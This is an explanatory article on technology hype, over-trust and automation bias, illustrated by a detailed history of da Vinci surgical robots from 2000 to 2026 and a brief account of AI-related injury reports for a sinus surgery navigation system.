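# Technology hype, over-trust in machines and the failure to check them

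## What hype and over-trust are, and the points at which a machine can be checked

Technology hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Hospitals, courts, companies and governments often buy machines and software amid such claims, before anyone has shown that the product works in their kind of setting, and some then act on its results without checking them. Sometimes the product works well. In other cases, patients, defendants or customers have been harmed by errors that a fairly ordinary test could have revealed.

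Hype is only one possible cause of the failure to check a machine. Managers may skip a test because they believe the machine is nearly perfect. They may also skip it because testing costs money, because the vendor keeps the workings secret, because the law presumes that the machine is right, or because finding a fault would embarrass the people who bought it. Telling these explanations apart requires fairly exact terms.

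### Hype

A claim is hype if the evidence for it was missing when someone made it, even if it later comes true. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the vision of self-driving cars could become real "right now". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but in 2017 nobody had shown that a car could drive itself safely.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, collects this and other examples from AI and sets a stricter standard of evidence than most writers. Thais counts a claim about an AI system as hype unless it follows from statistical or mathematical theory or rests on a properly designed, reproducible study whose result holds outside the original experiment. A good score on the vendor's own test data is some evidence, but it doesn't meet that last condition, because a disease-prediction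 tool that learned from one hospital's images may do worse on another's.

### Over-trust and automation bias

Over-trust means relying on a machine more than its actual reliability in that use justifies. The idea comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with equipment. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field its standard terms. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions with it. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that could help, and is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the people who must work alongside the machine, so that designers and managers leave them whatever tasks it doesn't do. Abuse can leave results unchecked even when nobody trusts the machine very much, for example when a manager cuts the staff who review its output.

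*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. Lee and See's example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not notice that the automated navigation had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is some paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

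It follows that trusting a good machine is no error. Nobody re-adds a pocket calculator's sums, and nobody should. A low rate of checking is therefore not enough to show over-trust; one also needs to know how often the machine is wrong and what a mistake costs. A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let *p* be the chance that a result is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

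*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs £20 and catches nine errors in ten, and an undetected error costs £10,000. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about one result in 450 is wrong. A buyer who believes the error rate is one in 1,000 will reasonably skip the check, but if the true rate is one in 50, each skipped check saves £20 and loses £180 on average. Hype could lead to this mistake by lowering the buyer's estimate of the error rate. Checking can also fail without hype. If the institution pays for the check but a patient or customer bears the loss, the institution may estimate the error rate accurately and still not check.

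Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. How much people rely on a machine does not always match how much they trust it, because workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect what they do. Evidence from real institutions mostly concerns behaviour, so it often shows that nobody checked, but much less often what the people involved believed.

In Lee and See's review, trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts each function of a machine according to how well that function works. Publicity tends to be general ("AI can read scans"), but reliability is specific to a product, its task and the population it is used on. Lee and See also report that a trusting disposition is a poor predictor of misuse, so gullible personalities alone do not explain the failure to check. In a 1993 experiment cited in the review, people who scored high on a scale of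 complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, against 18.7% for people who scored low.

Automation bias is narrower than over-trust. It is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook or discount evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, such as a spelling checker's bad correction. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, such as a misspelling the program did not underline. Automation bias requires a person who looks at the result, so an institution can over-trust a machine without automation bias if it arranges for nobody to check the output.

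### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", which Gartner, an American technology research and consulting firm, introduced in 1995. It is a curve on which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover to a realistic level. Linden and Fenn (2003) described its five stages for the firm's clients in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*.

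The *technology trigger* is a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release that draws attention while only laboratory prototypes exist. Media coverage builds, a few expensive and awkward products appear, and startups enter the market to profit from the attention. This is the *peak of inflated expectations*, which Gartner now describes as having "more hype than proof". Then the first products disappoint in public. In the *trough of disillusionment*, the press loses interest and many vendors merge or fail, though some early customers keep working with improved versions. On the *slope of enlightenment*, a wider range of companies learns from experience what the technology is good for. The *plateau of productivity* begins when roughly 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it. Linden and Fenn allowed five to eight years for an ordinary technology to go from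 trigger to plateau, two to four for a fast one, and one or two decades for a slow one.

According to Linden and Fenn, a growing number of companies study a technology at the peak of its hype, but most take no action. Gartner still describes the stage in much the same way. If that is right, hype alone does not explain why a particular hospital or agency buys early.

Gartner's hype cycle model has weak empirical support. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by consensus, guided at first more by the amount of hype than by the technology's maturity. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, photovoltaics and turning coal into gas for power generation), they compared the placements with counts of news articles and search requests.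 They concluded that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found results that did not fit the firm's reports. Part of the problem is that users of the model switch between expectation and visibility on the vertical axis, as Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*. The two can differ, because a technology can be very visible when many people are complaining about it.

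The model is even harder to test because Linden and Fenn themselves list so many exceptions that it is hard to think of a history that would count against it. Some technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, which they said included artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghosts" linger in the trough, and other technologies become extinct before they reach the plateau.

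The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimated how often technologies follow the hype cycle. It used Gartner's placements and its own calculations, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Of those that fell into the trough of disillusionment, about six in ten did not recover. Railways and the internet followed the cycle. Cloud computing and social media rose without a bust, and carbon nanotubes boomed but never recovered from their fall.

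*Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020) analysed 151 technologies from Gartner's charts of 2008 to 2017. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites it as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages, contrary to The Economist's figures. However, checking only whether technologies move along the curve on Gartner's charts is not a fair test, because the analysts drew the curve before placing technologies on it. The Economist's figures rest partly on the same placements and still show that the full journey is rare, so their result is harder to dismiss.

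Expectations can rise beyond the evidence and fall back without following a regular cycle. Shi and Herniman describe work by Alkemade and Suurs, who coded several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype dynamics in all three fuel technologies they followed. It is doubtful that the pattern is regular or that expectations recover as the hype-cycle curve predicts. The curve is still used as a guide to the present. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan briefing for public service organisations, places AI near the peak. Coyne's practical advice, to ask for evidence and run tests before committing, does not depend on the curve.

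### Four points at which someone can check

In a *review before sale*, a regulator or other outside body examines the evidence that a product works, most of which usually comes from the vendor. Much ordinary software never undergoes such a review. The review can establish at most that the product did what the vendor claims under the test conditions.

*Local validation* is a test that the adopting institution runs on its own cases. For instance, before any nurse sees an alert, a hospital can run a prediction program on last year's records and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. Coyne's questions for buyers are mostly about this kind of test: whether independent evaluations of the tool exist, what internal tests the organisation could run, and whether it could run them before committing to the purchase.

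*Output checking* means testing whether a particular result is right before acting on it. For example, a lawyer looks up the case that a program has cited, or a second doctor reads the scan. This works when someone can find the right answer independently, with much less work than doing the whole job by hand. Some outputs cannot be checked this way. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow, nobody can confirm it today, and if doctors treat the patient and the patient stays well, nobody may ever learn whether the prediction was right. Such software needs to be tested over many cases instead.

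*Monitoring* means recording and studying errors and harms once a system is in use. It can detect failures too rare to appear in any trial, and failures that begin when the patients, staff or software change. Its weakness is that it detects a failure only after the harm has happened. It also depends on users reporting faults and on someone having the authority and willingness to count them.

Failing to check a machine can mean two different things. An institution may act on an untested general claim that the system works, or works better than what it replaces, or a person may act on a single unchecked output. A surgeon operating with a robot watches every movement of the instruments, but there may be no good trial showing that patients do better with the robot. A clerk who copies figures from a well-tested program without checking them has the opposite problem, because a program that is generally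 reliable can still produce a wrong figure.

One check can partly stand in for another. Thorough validation can justify skipping output checks on a very reliable machine, and an easy, decisive check of every output can make it safe to use a machine whose general reliability is unknown. Problems arise when each party assumes that another has done the checking. A hospital may treat the regulator's approval as if it were local validation, while the regulator counts on doctors to catch individual errors.

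### Sensitivity and specificity

Validation needs a measure of success, and plain accuracy can mislead badly. For a machine that flags cases, such as a program that marks suspicious scans, the usual measures are sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged).

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a disease, and a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

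| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Do not have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The program classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 950 correctly, but it would be useless because it would miss every ill patient. Only 40 of the 135 flagged patients, about 30%, are ill, so a doctor who treats every flag as a diagnosis will be wrong about most of them.

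That 30% depends on the base rate, or how common the disease is. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had it, the same program would flag 240 of them along with 70 healthy people, and 77% of its flags would be correct. A vendor who tests in a specialist clinic can therefore report accurate figures that are a poor guide to how often the program's alerts will be correct in a general hospital. Sensitivity and specificity may also differ between sites, which is another reason to validate the program locally. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to designers who ignored the base rate when setting alarms, which then produced so many false alarms that operators began to ignore them.

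The table also shows a limit of output checking. Staff who review every flag can remove the 95 false ones, but they will not find the 10 missed patients unless somebody also looks at the 865 patients the program did not flag.

### How hype might lead to less checking

Sociologists who study expectations treat promises about technology as actions with consequences, not just as forecasts. Borup and colleagues (2006), quoted by Shi and Herniman, called expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future". In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) write of the "performative force of expectations", meaning that a widely shared promise helps to bring about what it describes. Investors put in money, companies hire, and competitors follow because they expect one another to move. According to Shi and Herniman's review, this happens so early in a technology's life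 because there are few measures of current performance at that stage, so expectations about future performance drive decisions.

Funding a technology on its promise is not necessarily foolish, because no one can show that it works until someone has paid to develop it. But the money and careers committed during development give people reasons not to look for bad news, and the same promise that wins a laboratory funding can also persuade a hospital to buy the product. These pressures could plausibly weaken checking in five ways. Each is a hypothesis that implies something we can look for in actual cases.

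Hype could reduce checking most directly by lowering a person's estimate of the chance of error, the *p* in the inequality above. Lee and See report that a person's initial trust draws on reputation and gossip as well as experience, and that general expectations matter most when the situation is ambiguous. A new user of a famous machine is in that situation. If hype works this way, people who have heard better things about the same machine should check it less, which experimenters can test directly, and they should check it more again once they have seen it fail.

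Fear of falling behind can lead an organisation to adopt a machine it does not believe in. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations facing uncertainty copy others they regard as successful or legitimate. Coyne gives fear of missing out as a reason why public bodies adopt AI too soon. An executive who privately doubts the product may still buy it, judging it safer to be wrong along with every rival than to be wrong alone. In such cases, one would expect to find more about competitors and prestige than about test results in the buyer's internal papers. One would also expect local validation to be the most neglected check, since it delays the launch.

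Thais argues that investors who expect quick returns reward developers for exaggerating, and that this shifts the job of evaluating claims to consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the skills or access to do it. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a standard image-recognition test and could then advertise the inflated result. If buyers rely mainly on the vendor's figures, independent tests should come late and show worse results than the vendor reported. Trade secrecy would produce the same pattern without hype, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of hype.

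Hype may also shift the burden of proof. Shi and Herniman cite the sociologist Kornelia Konrad's argument that collective expectations can come to be taken for granted. Once people assume that a machine works, anyone who reports an error has to show that the machine was at fault, often without access to its records, while nobody asks its owner to show that it was right. The sign of this shift is an institution blaming repeated complaints on the people who make them. A legal presumption or an institution's wish to protect itself can also shift the burden, even when the product was never hyped.

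The last route is distance from the technology. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed the designers and users of nuclear missile guidance systems for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), described a "certainty trough". The people who built the systems had doubts because they knew about the awkward assumptions and the tests that had gone badly. Outsiders hostile to the programme had more doubts. People in between, who were committed to the technology and used its results but did not produce them, were the most certain. MacKenzie offered this pattern as a sketch and did not measure it. It suggests that managers and purchasing officers in a hospital or government department will be surer of a product than its engineers are, and that warnings will get lost between the two groups.

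## Surgical robots, 2000 to 2026

A surgeon operates the da Vinci Surgical System, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical, from a console a short distance from the patient. The surgeon looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture of the inside of the body and moves hand controls. The machine turns those movements into movements of miniature instruments, which enter the body through small cuts. It removes the tremor of the surgeon's hands, and the instruments bend at a "wrist" near the tip. The machine makes no decisions during the operation. In ordinary keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, the surgeon also works through small cuts with a camera, but holds long instruments directly.

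With da Vinci, output checking is continuous. What went unchecked was the general claim that patients do better when their surgeon uses a robot.

### Clearance in 2000

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared da Vinci for laparoscopic surgery in July 2000. Intuitive used the 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The maker doesn't have to show that the product improves anyone's health. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that it doesn't have to run a prospective test on people either.

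Intuitive did have clinical results. According to the FDA's article on the clearance, 113 robotic operations for gallbladder disease or acid reflux were comparable in safety and effectiveness to 132 standard laparoscopic ones. The robotic operations took 40 to 50 minutes longer, which the agency attributed partly to lack of experience. The clearance file, indexed by the medical-software firm Innolitics, mentions a randomised study with a control group. It also contains a more basic argument for equivalence, that the working ends of the robot's instruments were "essentially identical in size and shape" to those of existing tools.

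This was reasonable evidence that a surgeon could remove a gallbladder about as safely with the robot as without it, but not that the robot gave better results. With only 113 operations, the study also had about a one-in-three chance of missing a complication that affects one patient in 100. Since neither operation treated cancer, the results could not show whether the robot affected how often tumours came back. By June 2002, the cleared uses also included radical prostatectomy, the removal of the whole prostate to treat cancer, according to Innolitics' *Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System, Model IS1000*.

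### Advertising by hospitals

Hospitals did much of the advertising themselves. *Robotic Surgery Claims on United States Hospital Websites* (Jin and colleagues, 2011) examined the websites of 400 randomly chosen American hospitals in June 2010. About 164 of the hospitals (41%) described robotic surgery on their sites. Of those, 73% used the manufacturer's stock pictures or text, and 33% linked to a manufacturer's website. Robotic surgery was clinically superior according to 86% of them, and 32% said that it gave better control of cancer. Only 2% said what they were comparing it with, and none mentioned any risk.

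Health professionals told KFF Health News that robotic surgery means smaller incisions, a shorter stay and less pain than open surgery, in which the surgeon makes one long cut (*As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?*). But laparoscopy also uses small incisions, and it costs less. A hospital that advertised a quicker recovery without saying "than after open surgery" was crediting the robot with a benefit that comes from small incisions.

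*The commercialization of robotic surgery* (Schiavone, Kuo and colleagues, 2012) found much the same among hospitals with more than 200 beds. Of 432 hospitals, 192 marketed robotic gynaecological surgery online. Most of these reported better results around the time of the operation, but only 3.7% discussed cost and 1.6% discussed complications. The figure for complications is close to the earlier study's finding on risk. Nearly half of the 192 hospitals (47.9%) described a comparison group, compared with 2% in the earlier study. The 2012 study looked at one specialty and may have counted comparisons more generously, so the 2% figure probably doesn't represent all robotic marketing.

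Such claims went far beyond the evidence for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. KFF Health News describes a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that compared robotic with laparoscopic hysterectomies over three years. The robotic operations cost about $2,000 more each, an increase of nearly a third, and had no significant clinical advantage. In March 2013 the American Congress of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advised reserving robotic hysterectomy for unusual and complex cases. It estimated that using robots for every hysterectomy would cost the country an extra $960 million to $1.9 billion a year.

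### How fast the robot spread

*Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) measured the growth of robotic surgery among 169,404 general surgery patients at 73 hospitals. The data came from a Michigan registry for which trained nurses read surgeons' operation reports, which are more dependable than billing codes. Between 2012 and the first half of 2018, the share of patients who had robotic surgery rose from 1.8% to 15.1%, and the share of surgeons who used a robot rose from 8.7% to 35.1%. Growth varied widely between operations.

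| Operation | Robotic share in 2012 | Robotic share in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Groin (inguinal) hernia repair | 0.7% | 28.8% |
| Removal of the rectum | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| Reflux surgery | 5.4% | 26.0% |
| Abdominal wall (ventral) hernia repair | 0.5% | 22.4% |
| Removal of part or all of the colon | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| Gallbladder removal | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Complex cancer resections | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Surgeons do not appear to have taken up the robot mainly where its precision seemed most useful. Complex cancer resections, which would fit that description, are at the bottom of the table. Groin hernia repair is at the top, although Sheetz and colleagues saw little theoretical benefit in using a robot for it. Observational studies had found no better outcomes with robots after groin hernia repair, gallbladder removal, colon surgery or kidney surgery. An episode of care could cost as much as 25% more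 than with laparoscopy.

The robot also partly displaced laparoscopy, a cheaper method that already gave patients small incisions. In the 23 hospitals that started robotic surgery during the study, the share of operations done by laparoscopy had been growing by 1.3 percentage points a year. Afterwards it shrank by 0.3 points a year. Groin hernia repair is a partial exception, and the best case for the robot's defenders. In the same hospitals, the share of open hernia repairs fell from 74.0% to 60.4%, while the laparoscopic share rose. Some of these patients may have had smaller cuts than they would have otherwise, perhaps because their surgeons found keyhole repair easier with a robot. The registry analysis cannot confirm this, because it did not adjust for differences between patients, such as obesity, that affect the choice of operation.

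### Why hospitals bought robots

Sheetz and colleagues could not measure the effect of marketing, but they cite earlier research in which patients in highly competitive hospital markets were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery as patients in uncompetitive ones. They also cite evidence that hospitals start advertising a robot as soon as they acquire one. They think economic pressure and the appeal of new technology may have been the strongest reasons for adoption.

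British surgeons describe a similar pressure. *Discussing surgical innovation with patients* (Zahra, Paramasivan and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 surgeons and 16 people who helped regulate new procedures in England's National Health Service. A urologist said that patients would go to a neighbouring hospital if theirs had no robot, so "if you wanted to be a centre you have to have a robot". A bowel surgeon had expected patients to be nervous about the machine but found that they assumed it was a superior treatment. The researchers interviewed no patients, so these are surgeons' accounts of what patients think. Surgeons may also have added to the demand. One described telling patients that the alternative to a newer technique was "the old-fashioned way", with a big cut in the stomach wall.

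This looks like fear of falling behind, but hype and competition are hard to separate here because a robot attracts patients only if they already believe it is better. Payment rules can also drive adoption, as they did with cancer-detection software for mammograms.

Surgeons had their own reasons to use robots, because laparoscopy is awkward and tiring, and a robot lets the surgeon sit down. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review by Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), cites average scores of 32.4 for robotic surgery and 45.6 for laparoscopy on a standard workload questionnaire, where a higher score means more strain. The reduced strain is a real advantage and might lengthen surgeons' careers, but hospitals did not advertise this benefit.

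Surgeons may operate more once their hospital has a robot. *Robotic Surgical System Adoption and Radical Prostatectomy Volume in Japan* (Funada, Kamei and colleagues, 2026) covers 288 Japanese hospitals. In 2016, the 77 hospitals that would later acquire their first robot removed an average of 33.9 prostates each, and the 22 that never bought one removed 34.4. By 2023, the averages were 56.8 and 39.3. After allowing for the different years of purchase, the researchers estimated that a robot added 17.4 operations per hospital per year (95% confidence interval 10.7 to 24.1).

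The researchers could not tell why prostate removals increased at hospitals with new robots. Other hospitals may have sent more patients to them. Or surgeons may have operated on men whom they would previously have left alone or treated differently, which would be more worrying because prostate removal can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction. The number of operations at hospitals that already had robots stayed roughly level, so the extra patients did not obviously come from there, but they could have come from hospitals outside the sample.

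### Training and approval inside the hospital

The FDA was still working with the manufacturer on a training programme for surgeons when it cleared da Vinci. Hospitals decide which of their surgeons may use a robot. According to Sheetz and colleagues, American surgeons can then largely use it for any procedure they judge suitable, so individual surgeons mostly decided whether to move from gallbladders to hernias or cancers.

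Keenan and colleagues cite estimates that surgeons need 150 to 250 operations to become proficient at robotic prostate removal, and about 91 to master robotic hysterectomy. Injuries to major blood vessels in prostate surgery cluster in a surgeon's first 50 cases. The robot's design adds to the difficulty. Until a 2024 model, da Vinci gave surgeons no sense of touch, so beginners had to learn to judge by eye how hard an instrument was pulling. The surgeon also sits apart from the patient and the rest of the team, and may be slower to notice bleeding or a perforation.

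Surgeons need many operations to become proficient at robotic surgery, so its average results are a poor guide for a particular patient. Patients would benefit from knowing how many such operations their surgeon has done, but few of the surgeons Zahra and colleagues interviewed reported discussing this. An inquest into the death of the first British patient to have robot-assisted heart surgery found that the patient had not been fully informed of its risk compared with open surgery. In the United States, Keenan and colleagues count 61 malpractice cases over robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021, and in nearly a third the patient alleged a lack of informed consent. Defendants won most of the verdicts, and 61 cases are very few for such a common type of surgery, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of how often things go wrong.

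English hospitals have committees that can require evidence before a surgeon starts a new procedure, but surgeons could often avoid that review by presenting the procedure as a variation on an established one. A surgeon whose committee had accepted this argument said that the technicalities "are lost on non-thoracic surgeons really, which is good". He was talking about new operations in general and did not mention robots, but 510(k) clearance has a similar weakness, because a device that resembles an existing one can be cleared without a test of its results.

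### What adverse event reports can measure

After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, which it collects in a public database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 14 years of these reports in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. They wrote a program that searched the records for robotic systems and sorted the free-text descriptions by type of operation, fault and injury. They then checked the program's results by hand.

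"Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery" (2016) counted 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 14.7% of reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument had fallen into the patient. Electrical arcing accounted for 10.5% and unintended movements of instruments for 8.6%. In about one report in ten, the team had to restart the system, switch to another method or reschedule the operation. Engineers can use these reports to redesign an instrument that sheds fragments, even without knowing exactly how often it does so.

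It is much less useful for deciding whether robotic surgery is safe. Let *R* be the number of reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic operations, and *s* the share of such harms that somebody reports. Let *b* be the number of harms that the same patients would have suffered with another surgical method, and *x* the extra harm due to the robot, which is negative if the robot is safer. Then

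*R* = *s* × (*b* + *x*).

The database supplies only *R*, the rate of reported injuries and deaths, which Alemzadeh and colleagues put at 83.4 per 100,000 procedures. If half of all harms are reported, the true rate is about 167. The robot would then cause 47 extra injuries and deaths per 100,000 if laparoscopy would have harmed 120 of the same patients, but would prevent 33 if laparoscopy would have harmed 200. The reports cannot show which case is true because they do not include injuries that were avoided.

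Even a change in *R* over time is hard to interpret. Total reports averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011 and peaked at about 1,000 in 2013, but reported injuries and deaths per procedure stayed fairly constant from 2007. The robots may have malfunctioned more often, or people may have become more willing to report small faults. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds and say they cannot tell from the data whether robotic surgery has more complications than other surgery. The FDA similarly told KFF Health News that reports alone are not enough to establish or compare rates.

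The reporting share *s* depends on hospitals recognising that a device might have contributed to an injury and telling the manufacturer, and on the manufacturer then telling the FDA. About 98% of the robotic surgery reports reached the agency from manufacturers and distributors. Cooper and colleagues (2013) checked this process by searching other sources for cases that should have been in the FDA's records. According to KFF Health News, they found 245 incidents in the FDA's records over nearly 12 years, including 71 deaths, and also identified eight cases of faulty reporting. In five of the eight, nobody had filed a report. In another, a patient had died after an operation in 2009, and the FDA received a matching report in 2010, two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the case.

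The researchers could find only incidents that were documented elsewhere, such as in a news story, so their eight cases do not give a rate of under-reporting. Intuitive objected that the study gave a misleading impression of systematic failure, because the company can report an event only once it learns of it. It also asked for a similar study of open and laparoscopic surgery, which is a fair request, because a comparison is hard to interpret if only one side's records have been searched.

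The surgeon John Monson told the radio station WRVO (2013) that hospitals record surgical complications thoroughly and that many peer-reviewed studies use those records, even if regulators do not always see them. He was right that the FDA's database was not the only source, but someone still has to combine the hospitals' records and compare similar patients. Sheetz and colleagues proposed that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pay for robotic surgery only if hospitals contributed to a registry, as it had done for stents in the carotid artery. A registry includes successful operations as well as failures, so researchers can at least calculate a failure rate.

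Reports to the FDA also miss outcomes that appear later, such as a cancer that returns two years after an apparently successful operation, because there is no malfunction to report.

### What the trials found

The most important randomised trial for robotic cancer surgery, the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, was published in 2018. By then, according to NEJM Clinician, minimally invasive surgery had largely replaced open surgery for removing the womb and surrounding tissue in early cervical cancer. Investigators at 33 centres randomly assigned 631 women to open or minimally invasive surgery. They stopped the trial early because the results were so much worse in the minimally invasive group. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the women in the open surgery group were alive without a recurrence, against 86.0% in the minimally invasive group.

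The trial's final analysis confirmed the harm. Healio's *Minimally invasive hysterectomy yields worse outcomes than open surgery in cervical cancer* (2022) reports that 43 of 319 women in the minimally invasive group had disease at four and a half years, against 11 of 312 in the open surgery group. Overall survival was also significantly worse in the minimally invasive group. Pedro Ramirez, a leader of the trial, told Healio that the result had greatly surprised the investigators, because earlier studies of patients' records had found the two methods equivalent. Such studies can mislead when surgeons choose the method for each patient. If they tend to choose minimally invasive surgery for women with smaller tumours, those women will do better for reasons unrelated to the operation.

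LACC mainly tested laparoscopy. Only 15.6% of the minimally invasive operations, roughly 50, were robotic. The results looked similar with and without a robot, but at the group's average recurrence rate, only about seven of 50 women would be expected to have a recurrence, too few to judge the robot separately. The trial does show that an operation with small incisions and a quick recovery can give worse cancer results, and that neither surgeons' impressions nor the records had revealed this.

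The FDA cleared the da Vinci surgical robot in 2000. In 2019 it warned against using robots to treat breast and cervical cancer. It was also concerned that so little was known about how surgeons were using robots in ordinary practice.

A trial now under way tests the robot itself against open surgery, and *ROCC/GOG-3043* (Leitao and Walker, 2025) describes its design. The investigators plan to randomly assign 840 women with early cervical cancer to robotic or open surgery and compare how many are alive and free of disease after three years. Each woman first has an MRI scan to confirm that the tumour is no larger than 4 cm and has not clearly spread. Surgeons must meet set qualifications, use specified techniques to contain the tumour, and not use an instrument that many surgeons insert through the cervix to move the womb. These rules address a suspicion that keyhole surgery did harm in LACC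 by letting tumour cells escape. The investigators will check for signs of harm after enrolling 370 and 640 women, and expect to finish in 2030. If the robotic group does as well as the open group, the result will support robotic surgery with these precautions, but not the way surgeons used it before 2018.

The results were different for rectal cancer. The REAL trial, which Chinese surgeons published in June 2025, compared robotic with laparoscopic removal of cancers in the middle and lower rectum. It included 1,240 patients at 11 hospitals that perform many such operations (Peking University, 2025). Within three years, the cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the laparoscopic group, or about one fewer local recurrence for every 42 patients who had robotic surgery. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.22 to 0.92, so the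 true benefit could be large or quite small.

More patients in the robotic group were alive without disease after three years (87.2% against 83.4%). Overall survival was 94.7% against 93.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the European Society of Coloproctology's summary of the trial (ESCP (2026)), the robotic group also had better urinary and sexual function in the first months, and men still had better sexual function after a year. The pelvis is narrow, especially in men, and long straight instruments are hard to manoeuvre in it. Instruments that bend could plausibly explain the better results by helping the surgeon to remove the whole tumour and spare the nerves around it.

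An earlier randomised trial had shown no benefit of robots for rectal cancer. An editorial published alongside REAL argued that the new trial was stronger because it was large enough and used surgeons of proven skill. It also warned that hospitals that do few of these operations, or have fewer resources, might not get the same results. The finding is therefore better evidence for robotic rectal surgery by experienced surgeons than for buying a robot for every hospital.

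In the Michigan table, surgeons used the robot for 28.8% of groin hernia repairs in 2018, although studies had found no benefit, and for 26.7% of rectal removals, where a good trial would find a benefit seven years later. Enthusiasm had led surgeons to adopt the robot for both operations at almost the same pace. In 2010, a third of the hospitals that advertised robotic surgery had promised better control of cancer, and nobody could have learned from their websites that this might prove true for rectal cancer and dangerously false for cervical cancer. Surgeons could have run trials like LACC and REAL much earlier, but Intuitive already had its clearance, and a hospital that waited for the results risked losing patients to its neighbours.

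### AI in sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows a surgeon where the instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Unlike with da Vinci, the surgeon relies on the machine for information that may be hard to confirm by eye. If the displayed position is wrong, even a careful surgeon can cut in the wrong place. The system had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The new software uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

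The Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared the reports the FDA received before and after the change. Before the change, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull, and in two others damage to a major artery allegedly led to a stroke.

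Eight reports in three years and 100 in four would be roughly a ninefold rise in the yearly number. But these are the same kind of reports as those on da Vinci, with the same weaknesses. Reuters gives no count of operations in either period, so wider use could explain part of the rise. Adding AI may also have made surgeons and lawyers more willing to blame the device. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. To attribute the injuries to AI, one would need to know how many operations used the new features and how often similar injuries happened without them.

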